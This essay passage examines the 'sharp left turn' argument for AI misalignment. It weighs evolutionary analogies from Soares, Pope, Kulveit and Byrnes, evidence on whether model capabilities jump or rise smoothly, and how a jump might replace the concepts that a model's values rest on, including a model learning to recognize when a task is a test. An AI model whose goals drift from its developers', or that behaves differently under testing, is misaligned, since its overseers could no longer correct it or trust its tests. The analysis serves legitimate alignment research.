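Natural selection favours *inclusive genetic fitness*, roughly the number of copies of its genes that an organism passes on, including through its relatives. Soares points out that selection didn't produce people who aim at this. Our ancestors had no concept of genes, and they ate because they were hungry and had sex because they enjoyed it. People now understand genes but still use contraception. Soares also cites how quickly, in evolutionary terms, humans surpassed every other species on measures such as airspeed, altitude and carrying capacity.

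Yudkowsky emphasizes that the break with fitness came late, long after humans had become generally intelligent, and quickly by the standards of natural selection. He says many of the conditions that had kept human behaviour in line with fitness failed at about the same time. He anticipates the objection that gradient descent is a different process, and answers that human evolution is the only observed case in which an outer optimization process produced a general intelligence. He argues that critics who set this case aside prefer data points in which nothing of the kind happened.

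Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replied that the sudden gain in human capabilities had a specific cause that AI training lacks. In most species, an animal learns a great deal during its life, but almost all of it is lost when the animal dies. Only its genes pass to the next generation, and they change slowly. Humans overcame this limit by passing on knowledge through culture.

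Pope estimates how much difference that made by assuming that a brain updates itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years. One brain then makes roughly 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution takes to make one. If only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns survives in its culture, that still leaves about 120,000 updates' worth of lasting progress per generation, so Pope concludes that culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genes.

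The numbers are rough, and the calculation treats a brain update and a genetic update as equally informative, which Pope thinks probably favors evolution. But the result doesn't depend much on the details. If only one part in 10 million survived, culture would still be more than a hundred times faster.

On this account, human brains had always learned far faster than evolution, and what changed was that their learning could accumulate for the first time, not that they suddenly became much better at it. Pope sees no comparable untapped learning in AI development. Developers use most of their computing power to train one large model, rather than training millions of small learners from scratch, deleting each one and making a single adjustment to the design. Researchers have tried methods with an inner and an outer loop of learning, but in one well-known case the inner loop used 10 to 40 times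 more computation than the outer one, and later work got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner loop. To reproduce the sharp left turn in human evolution, Pope says, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose objective didn't mention human values, give it billions of times more optimization power than the outer process, and let it run without supervision. He compares this to a car company that uses landmines as hubcaps, and says other carmakers have nothing to learn from the resulting explosions.

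Pope thinks AI progress could speed up sharply by other means, such as AIs that do AI research or collect their own training data. But he doesn't think we can learn how that would go from evolution, and he has said elsewhere that drawing lessons about machine learning from biological evolution is absurd.

Mowshowitz finds the three conditions too strict. He says it doesn't matter whether anyone builds the inner learner deliberately, and he sees no reason it should need a billionfold advantage when being better at the relevant tasks would be enough. Supervision could also be present but too weak. Natural selection still acts on culture, for instance, and monastic communities used to limit their own growth by having no children. But selection constrained culture better when culture changed slowly. Now that culture changes quickly relative to a human lifetime, many more people live in cultures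 with very low birth rates.

Pope answered that he had listed the conditions for a turn with the same causes as the human one, not for misalignment in general. That is a fair defence, but it means the list rules out only a turn with those causes. It leaves open whether some other process could let an AI learn much faster than its developers can correct it.

### How much the evidence is worth

Mowshowitz's main argument is that if civilization had developed steadily over millions of years, and people consciously tried to maximize their genetic fitness, we would surely find that reassuring about AI. What actually happened must therefore be at least some evidence for concern.

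In his reply, Pope contrasts two views of how likely the human turn would have been if learning systems had no general tendency to take such turns. Soares must think it would have been very unlikely, while Pope thinks it would have been almost certain because the cultural bottleneck fully explains it. To illustrate with numbers, suppose someone starts with a 20% credence in the general tendency and thinks it would have made the human turn certain.

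- If the turn had only a 10% chance without the tendency, observing it raises their credence to about 71%.
- If it had a 70% chance, their credence rises to about 26%.
- If it was certain either way, their credence stays at 20%.

The 20% is invented, but the pattern holds for any starting point. Mowshowitz is right that the human case is evidence unless the turn was exactly as likely without the tendency as with it, though it may be very weak evidence, as Pope says. How weak depends on how confident one is in Pope's explanation of what happened to humans.

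Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, disputed that explanation in 2023. He argued that genes were never the only channel between generations. Animals also pass things on through imitation, parental teaching, chemical signals and changes to their environment, such as beaver dams. In some regions of the monkey brain, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the monkey acts and when it sees another perform the same action, which suggests that monkeys have a lot of neural machinery for learning by imitation. If ways around the genetic bottleneck are so common, it is odd that such an enormous advantage went unused until humans came along.

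Kulveit thinks the decisive event may have been the start of cultural evolution, a second search process that runs on many brains at once. The trigger could have been small. He imagines a fantasy world in which a human ancestor who repeats one exact string of 128 bits can cast a spell that improves its fitness by half. The channel for passing on the string might have been wide enough for a long time, but nothing happens until someone finds the string. Sudden jumps are much more likely in such a world than in one where the channel slowly widens. Kulveit says only that we don't know enough to rule this out. Like Pope, he is sceptical of drawing strong conclusions from human evolution, including the conclusion that there will be discontinuities.

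One objection to Kulveit is that animals without symbolic language can't pass on much general knowledge, however many channels they have for doing so. But this may help his case, since symbolic language is the sort of innovation that could arrive quickly and unlock many others. The timing is hard to explain on any account. Neanderthal stone tools reportedly changed little over hundreds of thousands of years. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, or at least 15,000 generations, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. One reader of Pope's essay counted two turns in human history, the appearance of modern behaviour and the later rise of farming societies, and noted that Pope's bottleneck explains only the first.

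Kulveit's objections seem to make the human turn less than certain if Pope's view is right. They don't lower its probability anywhere near the 10% that would make it strong evidence, because Pope's arithmetic is still a good reason to expect fast progress once culture could accumulate. A modest update, close to the middle case above, seems about right.

Writers also disagree about whether humans strayed from fitness at all. According to Byrnes, Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace think a designer who wanted humans to spread their genes should be fairly pleased, because humans haven't gone extinct, most still want children, and their descendants might settle other planets. In the discussion of Kulveit's reply, one commenter compared some 8 billion humans with between 100,000 and 300,000 chimpanzees. Others objected that selection acts on genes, not on the species as a whole, and that birth rates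 in industrialized countries have fallen below replacement. The population figures show that a creature's motives can differ from what selection favoured without its numbers collapsing, at least so far. But the fall in birth rates is too recent for the figures to show that this can continue indefinitely.

Human evolution provides even less evidence for the second route to failure, in which a value breaks because its concept disappeared. If anything, it suggests that values can survive such changes. People have replaced their picture of the world many times, from spirits to atoms and genes, and they still like sweet food. Soares's complaint is that these likings survived, and that people didn't exchange them for a concern with fitness once they understood it. But the likings are also a poor counterexample, because sugar still produces pleasure whatever a person believes about chemistry, and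 that reward keeps retraining the liking. An AI that has finished value training gets no such continuing reward. Pope makes a related point when he says that ancient and modern humans are separate training runs in different environments, not one system trained in the first environment and then released into the second.

### Ev, a designer who comes back later

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution differs too much from AI training to settle detailed questions. He prefers to compare AI training with a person's lifetime learning, and the genome with the code that sets up this learning. To illustrate the comparison, he replaces evolution with a fictional demigod called Ev, who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness.

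In the thought experiment, Ev gives her humans a powerful learning algorithm and a set of innate drives, such as finding injury painful and sweet food pleasant. She tests the design in Africa, adjusts it until people behave in ways that serve their fitness, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, their brains have hardly changed, but almost everything else has. Some people care intensely about their tattoos or the position of Jupiter. Others dislike the drives she gave them and take drugs to suppress their appetite or prevent pregnancy. The drive to explore, which once led people to new territory, now keeps them indoors playing video games. Ev never managed to make people want fitness itself, which mattered little in the test environment but more as they gained the power to remake their surroundings.

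The story avoids Pope's main objection because it doesn't depend on a gap between slow genes and fast brains. Ev's humans change their own situation by inventing things, and then face choices that her tests never covered. Byrnes imagines that Ev also designed wasps and trees, and that they usually surprised her because something outside them had changed, such as the climate. Humans are the extreme case of a creature that causes such changes itself, and he expects any AI capable of open-ended learning to do the same.

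One of his examples also comes close to an ontology change. Suppose future medicine replaces DNA with an artificial molecule that never causes cancer. Ev should be content if she wanted people to pass on genetic information of any kind, but it is a disaster if she cared about DNA in particular. Byrnes says there is no answer to which goal she had, because she is fictional and either one would have led her to design the same humans. AI developers would face a real version of this problem. Their instructions and training examples may fit several goals equally well until the system invents something that satisfies some of them but not others, and by then the developers may disagree about which one they meant.

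Pope had already rejected defenses of the analogy that compare programmers to evolution, because programmers' choices and evolution are driven by very different things. His objection applies less to Ev than to a literal comparison with evolution, because Ev is an intelligent designer who runs tests and fixes problems, as programmers do. Byrnes uses her story to show how a sensible designer could be surprised, but it can't establish how often designers will be surprised, or how badly.

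The analogy is weaker on supervision. Ev was away for 100,000 years, while developers can inspect a network, test it in isolation and watch it as it works. Byrnes calls this an important objection. He doubts that testing before release can give high confidence, because a system that keeps learning will encounter ideas that no test included, but he thinks supervision during use could help considerably if people manage to keep it up. A commenter on his essay added that Ev specified her wishes through a few crude drives, whereas language models learn from millions of personal stories, court judgments and works of philosophy. That makes a model much more likely to know what people want, but doesn't by itself give it the same goals. On the first route to failure, the system understands what its developers meant.

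### What survives without evolution

If human evolution is set aside as evidence, Soares's asymmetry loses its best-known illustration, but the reasoning doesn't depend on it. A wrong belief still tends to spoil a system's plans, while a wrong goal doesn't, and most goals are still easier to achieve for a system that keeps running. Researchers can test these claims about feedback and incentives on trained networks. The argument does lose its evidence that the asymmetry is strong enough to defeat developers who are trying to correct for it, because human evolution is the only supposed case of something like that happening.

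The claims about suddenness lose more support if the analogy with human evolution fails, because it was the main basis for predicting both a sharp upturn in capabilities and the simultaneous failure of many safeguards. Without it, the case for a jump depends on mechanisms such as the capability overhang, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed as possibilities and didn't claim to have observed. Open-ended, autonomous learning doesn't guarantee a jump either. As one commenter on Pope's essay pointed out, if autonomous learning is less efficient than ordinary training and data remain plentiful, developers will keep using ordinary training. Autonomous learning would produce a fast takeoff only if it came with a sudden, large improvement in algorithms, and that improvement would produce a fast takeoff even without autonomous learning.

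The argument for the second route to failure never depended much on human evolution. Byrnes says that no historical precedent shows what happens when a designer fixes certain learned concepts as a system's permanent goals and the system then rebuilds its world model around them. Evolution instead gave humans drives that responded to sugar and pain, and these kept working after people's theories changed. The reply to the gradualist view therefore relies less on evolution than Soares's argument does, but it has no natural example of the failure it predicts. Its defenders have to find one in artificial networks, by showing that a gain in capability replaces the concepts a system's values depend on.

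## Whether capabilities jump or rise smoothly

The first premise of the reply is that some capability gains are abrupt relative to the training that shapes values. Since 2022, researchers have argued about whether language models' abilities jump or only seem to because of how people measure them. Most of their evidence compares separate models of different sizes, so it bears only indirectly on the premise. But if every reported jump were an artefact of measurement, there would be little reason to believe the premise.

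### The 2022 reports and the objection to them

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Wei and colleagues listed 137 examples. These worried people who work on safety, because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models, and a dangerous ability might appear the same way.

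Three-digit addition became a standard example of a sudden capability gain. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites results from Ganguli and colleagues (2022). A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Over the same range of sizes, the models' average error in predicting text fell smoothly.

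The gain looks sudden partly because the model sizes are unevenly spaced. Going from 6 to 13 billion parameters is about one doubling, while going from 13 to 175 billion is nearly four. The comparison includes no model between 13 and 175 billion, so it can't show whether accuracy jumped at a particular size or rose steadily.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) offers a more general explanation. It argues that the models improve smoothly and that harsh scoring makes the improvement look sudden. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and a test gives credit only when every token is right. If each token has the same chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect answer is the chance for a single token raised to the twentieth power.

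| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

The middle column falls steadily as the model gets better. The last column barely moves at first and then rises sharply. More than half of its total gain comes between 95% and 99% per token. Someone who saw only the last column would think the model had suddenly learned the task.

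Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to model size through scaling laws, the regular curves that describe how error falls as models grow. In their illustration, a model with *N* parameters has an average loss of (*N*/*c*)^α per token, where *c* is a positive constant and α a negative one, so the loss shrinks as *N* grows. The chance of a correct token is then exp(−(*N*/*c*)^α), and if errors are independent, the chance of getting *L* tokens right is that probability to the power *L*. They acknowledge that real errors aren't independent, but the approximation produces curves with the same shape as the published ones.

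Small tests make the effect worse. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of scoring zero on a 50-question test, and a reader who saw that score would conclude that the model can't do the task at all.

To test the explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues gave the GPT-3 family two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions. Ability seemed to appear suddenly in the largest model when they scored answers by exact match, but performance improved smoothly with size when they scored the same answers by roughly how many tokens needed changing to correct them. Once they used many more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also looked at the emergent abilities others had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks. More than 92% of these cases used either exact match or a multiple-choice grade, both of which give full marks or nothing. They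 also produced "emergent abilities" in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough measure.

If this were the full explanation, it would seriously weaken the reply to the gradualist view, because value training would have no abrupt change inside the model to keep up with. The effects in the world could still be abrupt. A program with one wrong token may not run, and someone who knows 19 digits of a 20-digit code can't open the safe. So a model may go quickly from useless to useful at a task while very little changes inside it. The reply's second premise requires that the model has replaced its concepts, and a sudden gain in usefulness gives no reason to think it has.

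Berti and colleagues are not persuaded by the objection. They point out that 4237 + 5487 is 9724, and that a model answering 2724 has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. They say we learn little about arithmetic from a measure that treats this answer as nearly right. Their criticism seems only partly fair. Counting wrong digits is a poor way to grade a sum, but Schaeffer and colleagues needed it only to detect partial learning, and a model that gets three of four digits right has presumably learned something.

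Berti and colleagues' other complaints are stronger. Schaeffer and colleagues searched for emergence using a score that divides the total gain across model sizes by the median gain from one size to the next. Berti and colleagues say the cut-off of 100 is too strict. Four models of increasing size that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would together get only 8.5, though most people would call the last step a jump. Berti and colleagues also note that Wei and colleagues had already found sharp improvements on a few tasks, including ones about the periodic table and phonetic spelling, under scoring that gave partial credit. The metric objection explains many of the 2022 cases, probably most, but these tasks suggest that it doesn't explain them all.

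### Thresholds that survive better measurement

Later researchers responded to the objection by looking for jumps using continuous measures. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, also compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. Pretraining loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token. They used it because a small model trained on a lot of text can be better than a large one trained on little. They trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size.

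Scores on eight of the benchmarks improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a collection of exam questions, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematical word problems. On these four, models of every size did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.

Du and colleagues rechecked the two exam benchmarks with continuous measures. The probability that a model gave to the correct answer showed the same threshold. The Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth (so lower is better), started to improve before the threshold. But until they crossed it, the models did no better than 0.75, the score of a model that knows nothing and gives each of four options a probability of 25%. Before then they were probably only learning to be less confident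 in their guesses, rather than making the gradual progress that Schaeffer and colleagues would predict.

Berti and colleagues write that performance improved abruptly once the loss passed the critical value, but Du and colleagues themselves say that it "gradually climbs". Their curves go from flat to rising without a jump. Extrapolating from the flat part would not predict the rise, but developers who are watching will see it begin and can respond while it continues. In the lag model, a gradual rise like this is closer to spreading the shift over 20 updates than to making it all at once.

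Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found a much more abrupt gain. They invented biographies of 320,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer, and mixed them into ordinary web text. They then trained models of different sizes on this text and had them complete sentences such as one giving a person's birthplace. Small models remembered almost none of the biographies, but accuracy jumped to more than 60% once models passed a critical size.

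The share of biographies in the training text had a threshold too. In a version with 1.28 million people, a model with 410 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 30% of the text, and about 80% of the facts when they made up 40%. More training didn't help below the threshold. One small model saw each biography about 3,000 times and still couldn't recall the facts. The transitions also showed up in validation loss, a continuous measure of error on held-out text, so all-or-nothing scoring can't have caused them.

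Gu and colleagues explain the thresholds by comparing a network to someone packing a knapsack. A model has limited capacity, and it minimizes its overall error by using each unit where it helps most. In a small model, learning general patterns of English reduces error more than learning the birthplace of someone rarely mentioned. A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns, so at some size the biographies become the better use of its remaining capacity. Because the biographies are all equally common, they become worth learning at about the same model size.

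This explanation separates sharpness from unpredictability, which people often conflate when they discuss emergence. The transitions Gu and colleagues found are sharp, but the critical share of biographies follows a power law in model size, so researchers can measure it at several sizes and estimate it for others. Gu and colleagues confirmed the pattern on facts from Wikipedia. Developers who know that a jump is coming can schedule more tests and more value training around it, which makes it harder to defend the reply's fourth premise, that nothing repairs the mismatch in time.

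In practice the forecast may be difficult to make, because it requires knowing which kind of text teaches the ability and how much of it the training data contain. Nobody has sorted a real web corpus by every ability it might teach. Gu and colleagues warn that testing small models on a narrow subject may reveal little or nothing about how larger models will do. Memorized birthplaces are also limited evidence about the reply, because a model that suddenly knows 300,000 more people can hold all the new facts in the concepts of person, city and employer that it already had.

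### The same recipe, different results

Nearly all of these studies train one model at each size, because training is expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) checked what happens when the same model is trained again, using 200 different seeds at each model size. A seed is a number that fixes a network's random starting weights and the random order in which it reads its data. They trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

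At many sizes the networks split into two groups, one that had learned to handle the longer sums and one that hadn't, with few in between. So the shape of a scaling curve depended on the random seed. On a similar counting task with 250 seeds, one seed produced a dramatic jump and another an almost straight line, although the training data and settings were identical.

As the networks got larger, the proportion of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common outcome switched abruptly from failure to success. For example, if 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of runs succeed at four successive sizes, the most common outcome changes between the second size and the third, even though the success rate rises by the same amount at every step. The success rate did have one discontinuity. No network succeeded below a certain minimum size, and when Zhao and colleagues increased the number of layers, a distinct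 group of successful runs appeared all at once at three layers. Most runs still failed until the networks were considerably larger.

Zhao and colleagues anticipated the metric objection and tested it. They replaced exact match with the model's largest error on any one token of the answer, which changes continuously as the model changes, and still found the two groups. Each network had either learned the method or not, and no choice of scoring removed the gap between the groups.

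Their experiment with a real language model is less clean but closer to what developers do. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, reset some of the parameters near its output to random values, and continued training it on mixtures of news articles and MMLU exam questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture.

- When exam questions made up 5% of the text, most copies scored close to zero, because they didn't answer in multiple-choice form at all.
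- At 10%, some copies still scored near zero, while others reached 25% (what random guessing gives) or more.
- Above 20%, all 80 copies scored around 25% or better.

A version of Qwen2.5 three times larger had no such split at 10%, and consistently reached the level of guessing or above.

The copies' overall training losses formed a single smooth cluster, without the two groups seen in their exam scores. Someone monitoring only the loss would have thought the copies were much the same, when some had a skill that others completely lacked. But that skill was mostly answering with a valid option, which is far from a new understanding of the world. This also suggests a mundane explanation for some of the thresholds on exam benchmarks, including part of what Du and colleagues found, but not for the threshold on word problems, where the model has to write out an answer.

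Chance can have large effects on training. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) cites an experiment in which changing one initial weight by about 0.0000000001 altered the result as much as starting again with completely different weights. Havlík, a philosopher, thinks that disputes over metrics miss the point, and that abilities emerge in networks much as large-scale order does in other complex systems. Others in that tradition want to see a new mechanism inside the network before they call an ability emergent. The first premise doesn't depend much on who is right about the word, since a gain can be abrupt whether or not it counts as emergent.

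A developer who trains one flagship model at a time can see a skill appear suddenly even if the odds of acquiring it rise smoothly with scale. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of acquiring some skill at this year's scale and a 60% chance at next year's. If only next year's model acquires it, the skill goes from absent to present in one generation. To find out that the odds were rising smoothly, the developer would have to train many copies at each scale, which Zhao and colleagues describe as prohibitively expensive for large models.

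### Thousands of models at once

The best evidence for smoothness comes from pooling large numbers of models. Sun and Wang (2025), as reported by Berti and colleagues, analysed two snapshots of a public leaderboard for open models. The first had 1,186 models with scores on six benchmarks, and the second had 4,569 models with scores on six harder ones. Sun and Wang found no sharp transition on any of the twelve benchmarks as models got bigger. The curves were continuous and often wavy. Gains levelled off at around 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and around 84 billion on the harder ones, and beyond that point larger models did worse on three of the harder benchmarks.

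These results are strong evidence against the idea that language models in general acquire an ability at a particular size, but much weaker evidence against jumps in individual models. The leaderboard mixes models that different developers trained on different data. If each of 100 model families went from 0% to 100% on a task in a single step, but at a different size, the average over all of them would rise gradually and show no jump. Zhao and colleagues' results are a small-scale version of this, with random seeds in place of developers. Sun and Wang also fitted smooth curves to their data, which tends to smooth out any abrupt changes. Their finding is therefore compatible with Zhao and colleagues', and both groups are probably right about what they measured.

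Averaging over questions can mislead in the same way. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) sorts test questions by difficulty and finds that models get better on some groups of questions while getting worse on others. The overall score looks flat while the two trends cancel, then appears to rise suddenly when they stop cancelling. An average can therefore make gradual changes look like a jump, and it can also hide a real jump.

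### Progress at the frontier

The comparisons so far are by model size, data or loss, but we can also ask whether the best available model improves steadily over time. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to its September 2026 analysis, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, with no obvious breaks. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026, a slightly faster rate of 16 points a year.

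The two largest steps in the record came in late 2024, with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1. They were the first reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. Each raised the record by about 6 points, or roughly five months of progress at the usual rate. The change in training method may explain why these steps were the largest, but even they were modest. A developer whose value training had fallen five months behind could presumably catch up, whereas Soares describes a change that no amount of catching up would fix.

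Epoch also estimates that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. If concepts change roughly in proportion to scores on this index, the mismatch in the lag model would also nearly double, unless value training improved too. A developer could go from a safe level of mismatch to an unsafe one by applying the same methods that had worked before to models that improve faster.

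Scores on individual benchmarks can rise much faster than the index. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. When the foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the foundation's standard test software.

This apparent jump may reflect steady improvement. If we treat the score as a success rate, the odds of success were about 1 to 199 in March, 3 to 7 in July and 5 to 3 in September. They multiplied by about 86 over the first four months and by about 4 over the next six weeks, which is roughly a threefold increase each month in both periods. On a logarithmic scale, the three odds lie close to a straight line, as we would expect if some underlying ability were improving steadily and passing through the range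 where this test is sensitive. Three points from different developers' models can't establish that, and someone who wants to make a jump disappear can usually find a scale that hides it. The calculation shows only that a rise from almost nothing to 62.7% in half a year is compatible with steady progress.

Another result from September is harder to describe as gradual. On the day GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, the foundation also ran the same model with different software, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context, and it scored 99.9%. The extra 37 points came without any further training. This resembles the capability overhang that Krakovna and colleagues described, with better context management making the existing capability usable. It also clearly meets the first premise, since value training had no chance to keep pace. But better context management lets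 a model use what it already understands over a longer task, and there's no particular reason to think it replaced any of the concepts that Astra's values depend on.

### What a steady average can hide

These results make a good case for the gradualist view. Overall loss falls smoothly with scale, and so does the error on each token in many of the tasks that first seemed to show sudden abilities. Across thousands of open models, there is no common size at which an ability suddenly appears. The best models have improved at a fairly constant rate for two years, and the largest departure from that rate was equivalent to a few months of progress. Researchers have also started to predict the sharp thresholds that exist. A gradualist can reasonably argue that a developer who measures carefully, with continuous metrics and large tests, will rarely be surprised, and that each round of value training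 will be applied to a model only somewhat different from the last.

If most abilities had leapt together at some point in the models developed so far, the leap would show in the loss and in the Epoch index, and it doesn't. This is evidence against the version of the sharp left turn that Krakovna and colleagues describe as capabilities generalizing to many fields at once in a discrete jump. It doesn't rule out such a jump in future models. Du and colleagues caution that larger models may or may not reach new tipping points, and the two big steps of 2024 show that a trend measured under one training method might not hold under the next.

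A smooth aggregate is much weaker evidence about individual skills. Suppose an index is the average of 40 skills, and every month a different one goes from 0% to 100% overnight. The index rises by a steady 2.5 points a month, even though every skill jumped. In reality, some skills surely improve gradually and others appear quickly. But the index could rise in a straight line with any mixture of the two, so we can't use it to work out how many skills jump. Experiments on individual skills can show this, and Zhao et al. and Gu et al. both found real jumps that way.

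The first premise is probably true if it means only that some gains are abrupt, but the evidence for it is narrow. The clearest jumps come from studies of small models that learned to add long numbers or recite invented biographies, and none of these studies followed a model through a jump after value training had begun.

The reply also depends on which skills jump. They must be skills that could change how a model classifies the situations its values apply to, such as recognizing when a task is a test. An index built from standard benchmarks gives little warning of a jump in a skill the benchmarks don't measure, and the published trend could barely change when the jump happens.

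## Whether a capability jump replaces a model's concepts

A model's test score can jump while its concepts stay the same, as probably happened when different software managed GPT-6 Astra's context. The reply's second premise requires the gain in capability to replace, split or merge the concepts in which the model holds its values, and a test score can't show whether that has happened.

### What can lie behind a jump

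A sudden capability gain can come from better use of concepts a model already has. For example, a model that could never detect fraud in company accounts might become able to because it learned to take notes and no longer loses its place in long files. It may already have had the concepts it needed, such as company, invoice and payment, and known how to check one document against another.

Or the model may have learned a new procedure, such as following a payment through several companies to see whether the money returns to where it started. It would still represent the accounts as companies, invoices and payments, but combine those concepts in a new way.

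It is also possible that the model no longer treats the company as a basic unit. It may instead represent centres of control, so that two firms with the same owner count as one and a firm that two rivals secretly share counts as two. These would be new concepts, and a rule against passing information between companies would no longer have a clear meaning.

All of these changes could produce the same leap on a fraud test, so researchers have to look inside the network to tell them apart. They often use a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a concept from a network's internal states. For example, they could train a probe before the jump to detect whether two invoices come from the same company, then apply it after the jump without retraining it. If the probe still works, the concept has probably survived, and the jump came from better use of the concept or from a new procedure. Researchers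 can distinguish these two by intervening on the network, for instance by swapping the internal states for one company with those for another and checking which later steps change. If the model has learned a new procedure, the concept will affect steps that it didn't affect before.

A probe can mislead researchers whether it fails or keeps working. It may fail although the concept is intact, because training has shifted all the internal states together, much as rotating the grid on a street map makes the old grid references useless without moving any streets. Researchers can check for this by fitting a simple transformation from the new states back to the old ones. If the old probe works again on the transformed states, the concept has survived in new coordinates. A probe may also keep working although the concept has split. For example, a probe for carbon would still correctly detect carbon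 after the model had learned to distinguish carbon-12 from carbon-14. Researchers therefore also have to look for distinctions they can read from the new states but not from the old ones.

### The Krakauer criterion

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) proposes a stricter test of whether an ability is emergent. The test comes from the study of complex systems, where a system has an emergent property if a new and simpler description is enough to predict its behaviour. For example, an engineer can predict how water flows from a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure, without tracking any molecules. To show emergence in a neural network, researchers would have to find a small set of internal variables that explain and predict a behaviour without reference to the individual weights.

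Nothing in this definition requires a sudden change, and a sudden change doesn't satisfy it. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a program that doesn't work until someone adds its final control loop. Its performance then leaps, but nothing about the rest of the program has been reorganized. They list five signs of emergence and expect at least some of them to be present:

- a new organization that appears as the system grows
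- a rapid transition to a new organization
- compressed internal representations that the system uses
- a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities
- abilities that carry over from one task to another

Krakauer and colleagues think claims of emergence in language models need especially careful checking, because training fits every part of the network to an enormous body of human text. A model may perform well because it has absorbed many particular patterns, with no simpler description behind them. One of their candidates for real emergence is OthelloGPT, a network that other researchers trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. It formed an internal representation of the board, although nobody had shown it one. But a later study claimed that this representation was closer to a large collection of rules of thumb, and Krakauer and colleagues see only weak evidence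 that the network relies on it to choose legal moves.

Berti and colleagues adopt the criterion in their survey, asking whether a small internal circuit tracks an ability, whether altering the circuit changes the behaviour, and whether the circuit predicts the behaviour without the rest of the weights. They report that most of the 137 emergent abilities that Wei and colleagues listed have not been tested this way. We therefore don't know which kind of change produced most of the jumps that started the debate.

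The criterion doesn't quite match the reply's second premise. A network could form a simple new description while keeping all its old concepts, which would count as emergence but leave intact everything its values depended on. It could also split an old concept in a way that simplifies nothing. This could leave a value without a clear meaning, even though it wouldn't count as emergence. So the criterion helps to rule out jumps where nothing inside the network was reorganized, but researchers would still have to check what happened to the old concepts.

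### Grokking on modular addition

The best-understood jump of this sort comes from a very small network. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-layer transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113. Sums wrap around after 112, like hours on a clock, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

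Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network does this. It represents each number as an angle, so that the numbers lie around a circle, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. It does this at several speeds, or frequencies, at once. At frequency *k*, the number *a* becomes the angle 2π*ka*/113. For each possible answer *c*, the network then computes

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

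which equals 1 when *c* is the right answer and is smaller for every other number from 0 to 112. One frequency would not separate the answers well. At *k* = 14, an answer that is off by 8 still gets 0.998. The network therefore adds up the results for five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would get a total of 5 and the answer that is off by 8 only about 1.4.

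When the researchers removed these frequencies from the network, its performance fell to chance. Removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved performance. This is close to what Krakauer and colleagues ask for, since a few angles predict the network's answers and altering them changes its behaviour.

Nanda and colleagues then computed two new measures across the training run. The *restricted loss* is the network's error when it can use only the five frequencies, so it falls as the trigonometric method improves. The *excluded loss* is its error on the training pairs when it can't use those frequencies, so it rises as the network stops relying on memorized answers.

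| Epochs | Phase | Error on unseen pairs | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorization | High | The five frequencies play no part |
| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | Still high | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall |
| 9,400–14,000 | Cleanup | Drops suddenly | Restricted loss keeps falling and the memorized answers disappear |

Weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks weights unless they are useful enough, removes the memorized answers once the trigonometric method works and makes them unnecessary.

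This changes the network's concepts as well as its procedure. A network that has memorized its answers can treat 36, 37 and 38 as unrelated symbols, whereas the fully trained network places them on circles and calculates with their positions. The new method also replaces the old one rather than just adding to it, which fits the premise.

The gradualist can answer that this replacement wasn't sudden. It took more than 12,000 epochs, and most of the new method was in place before the test score moved. In the lag model, training would have had time to adjust values during a shift this gradual.

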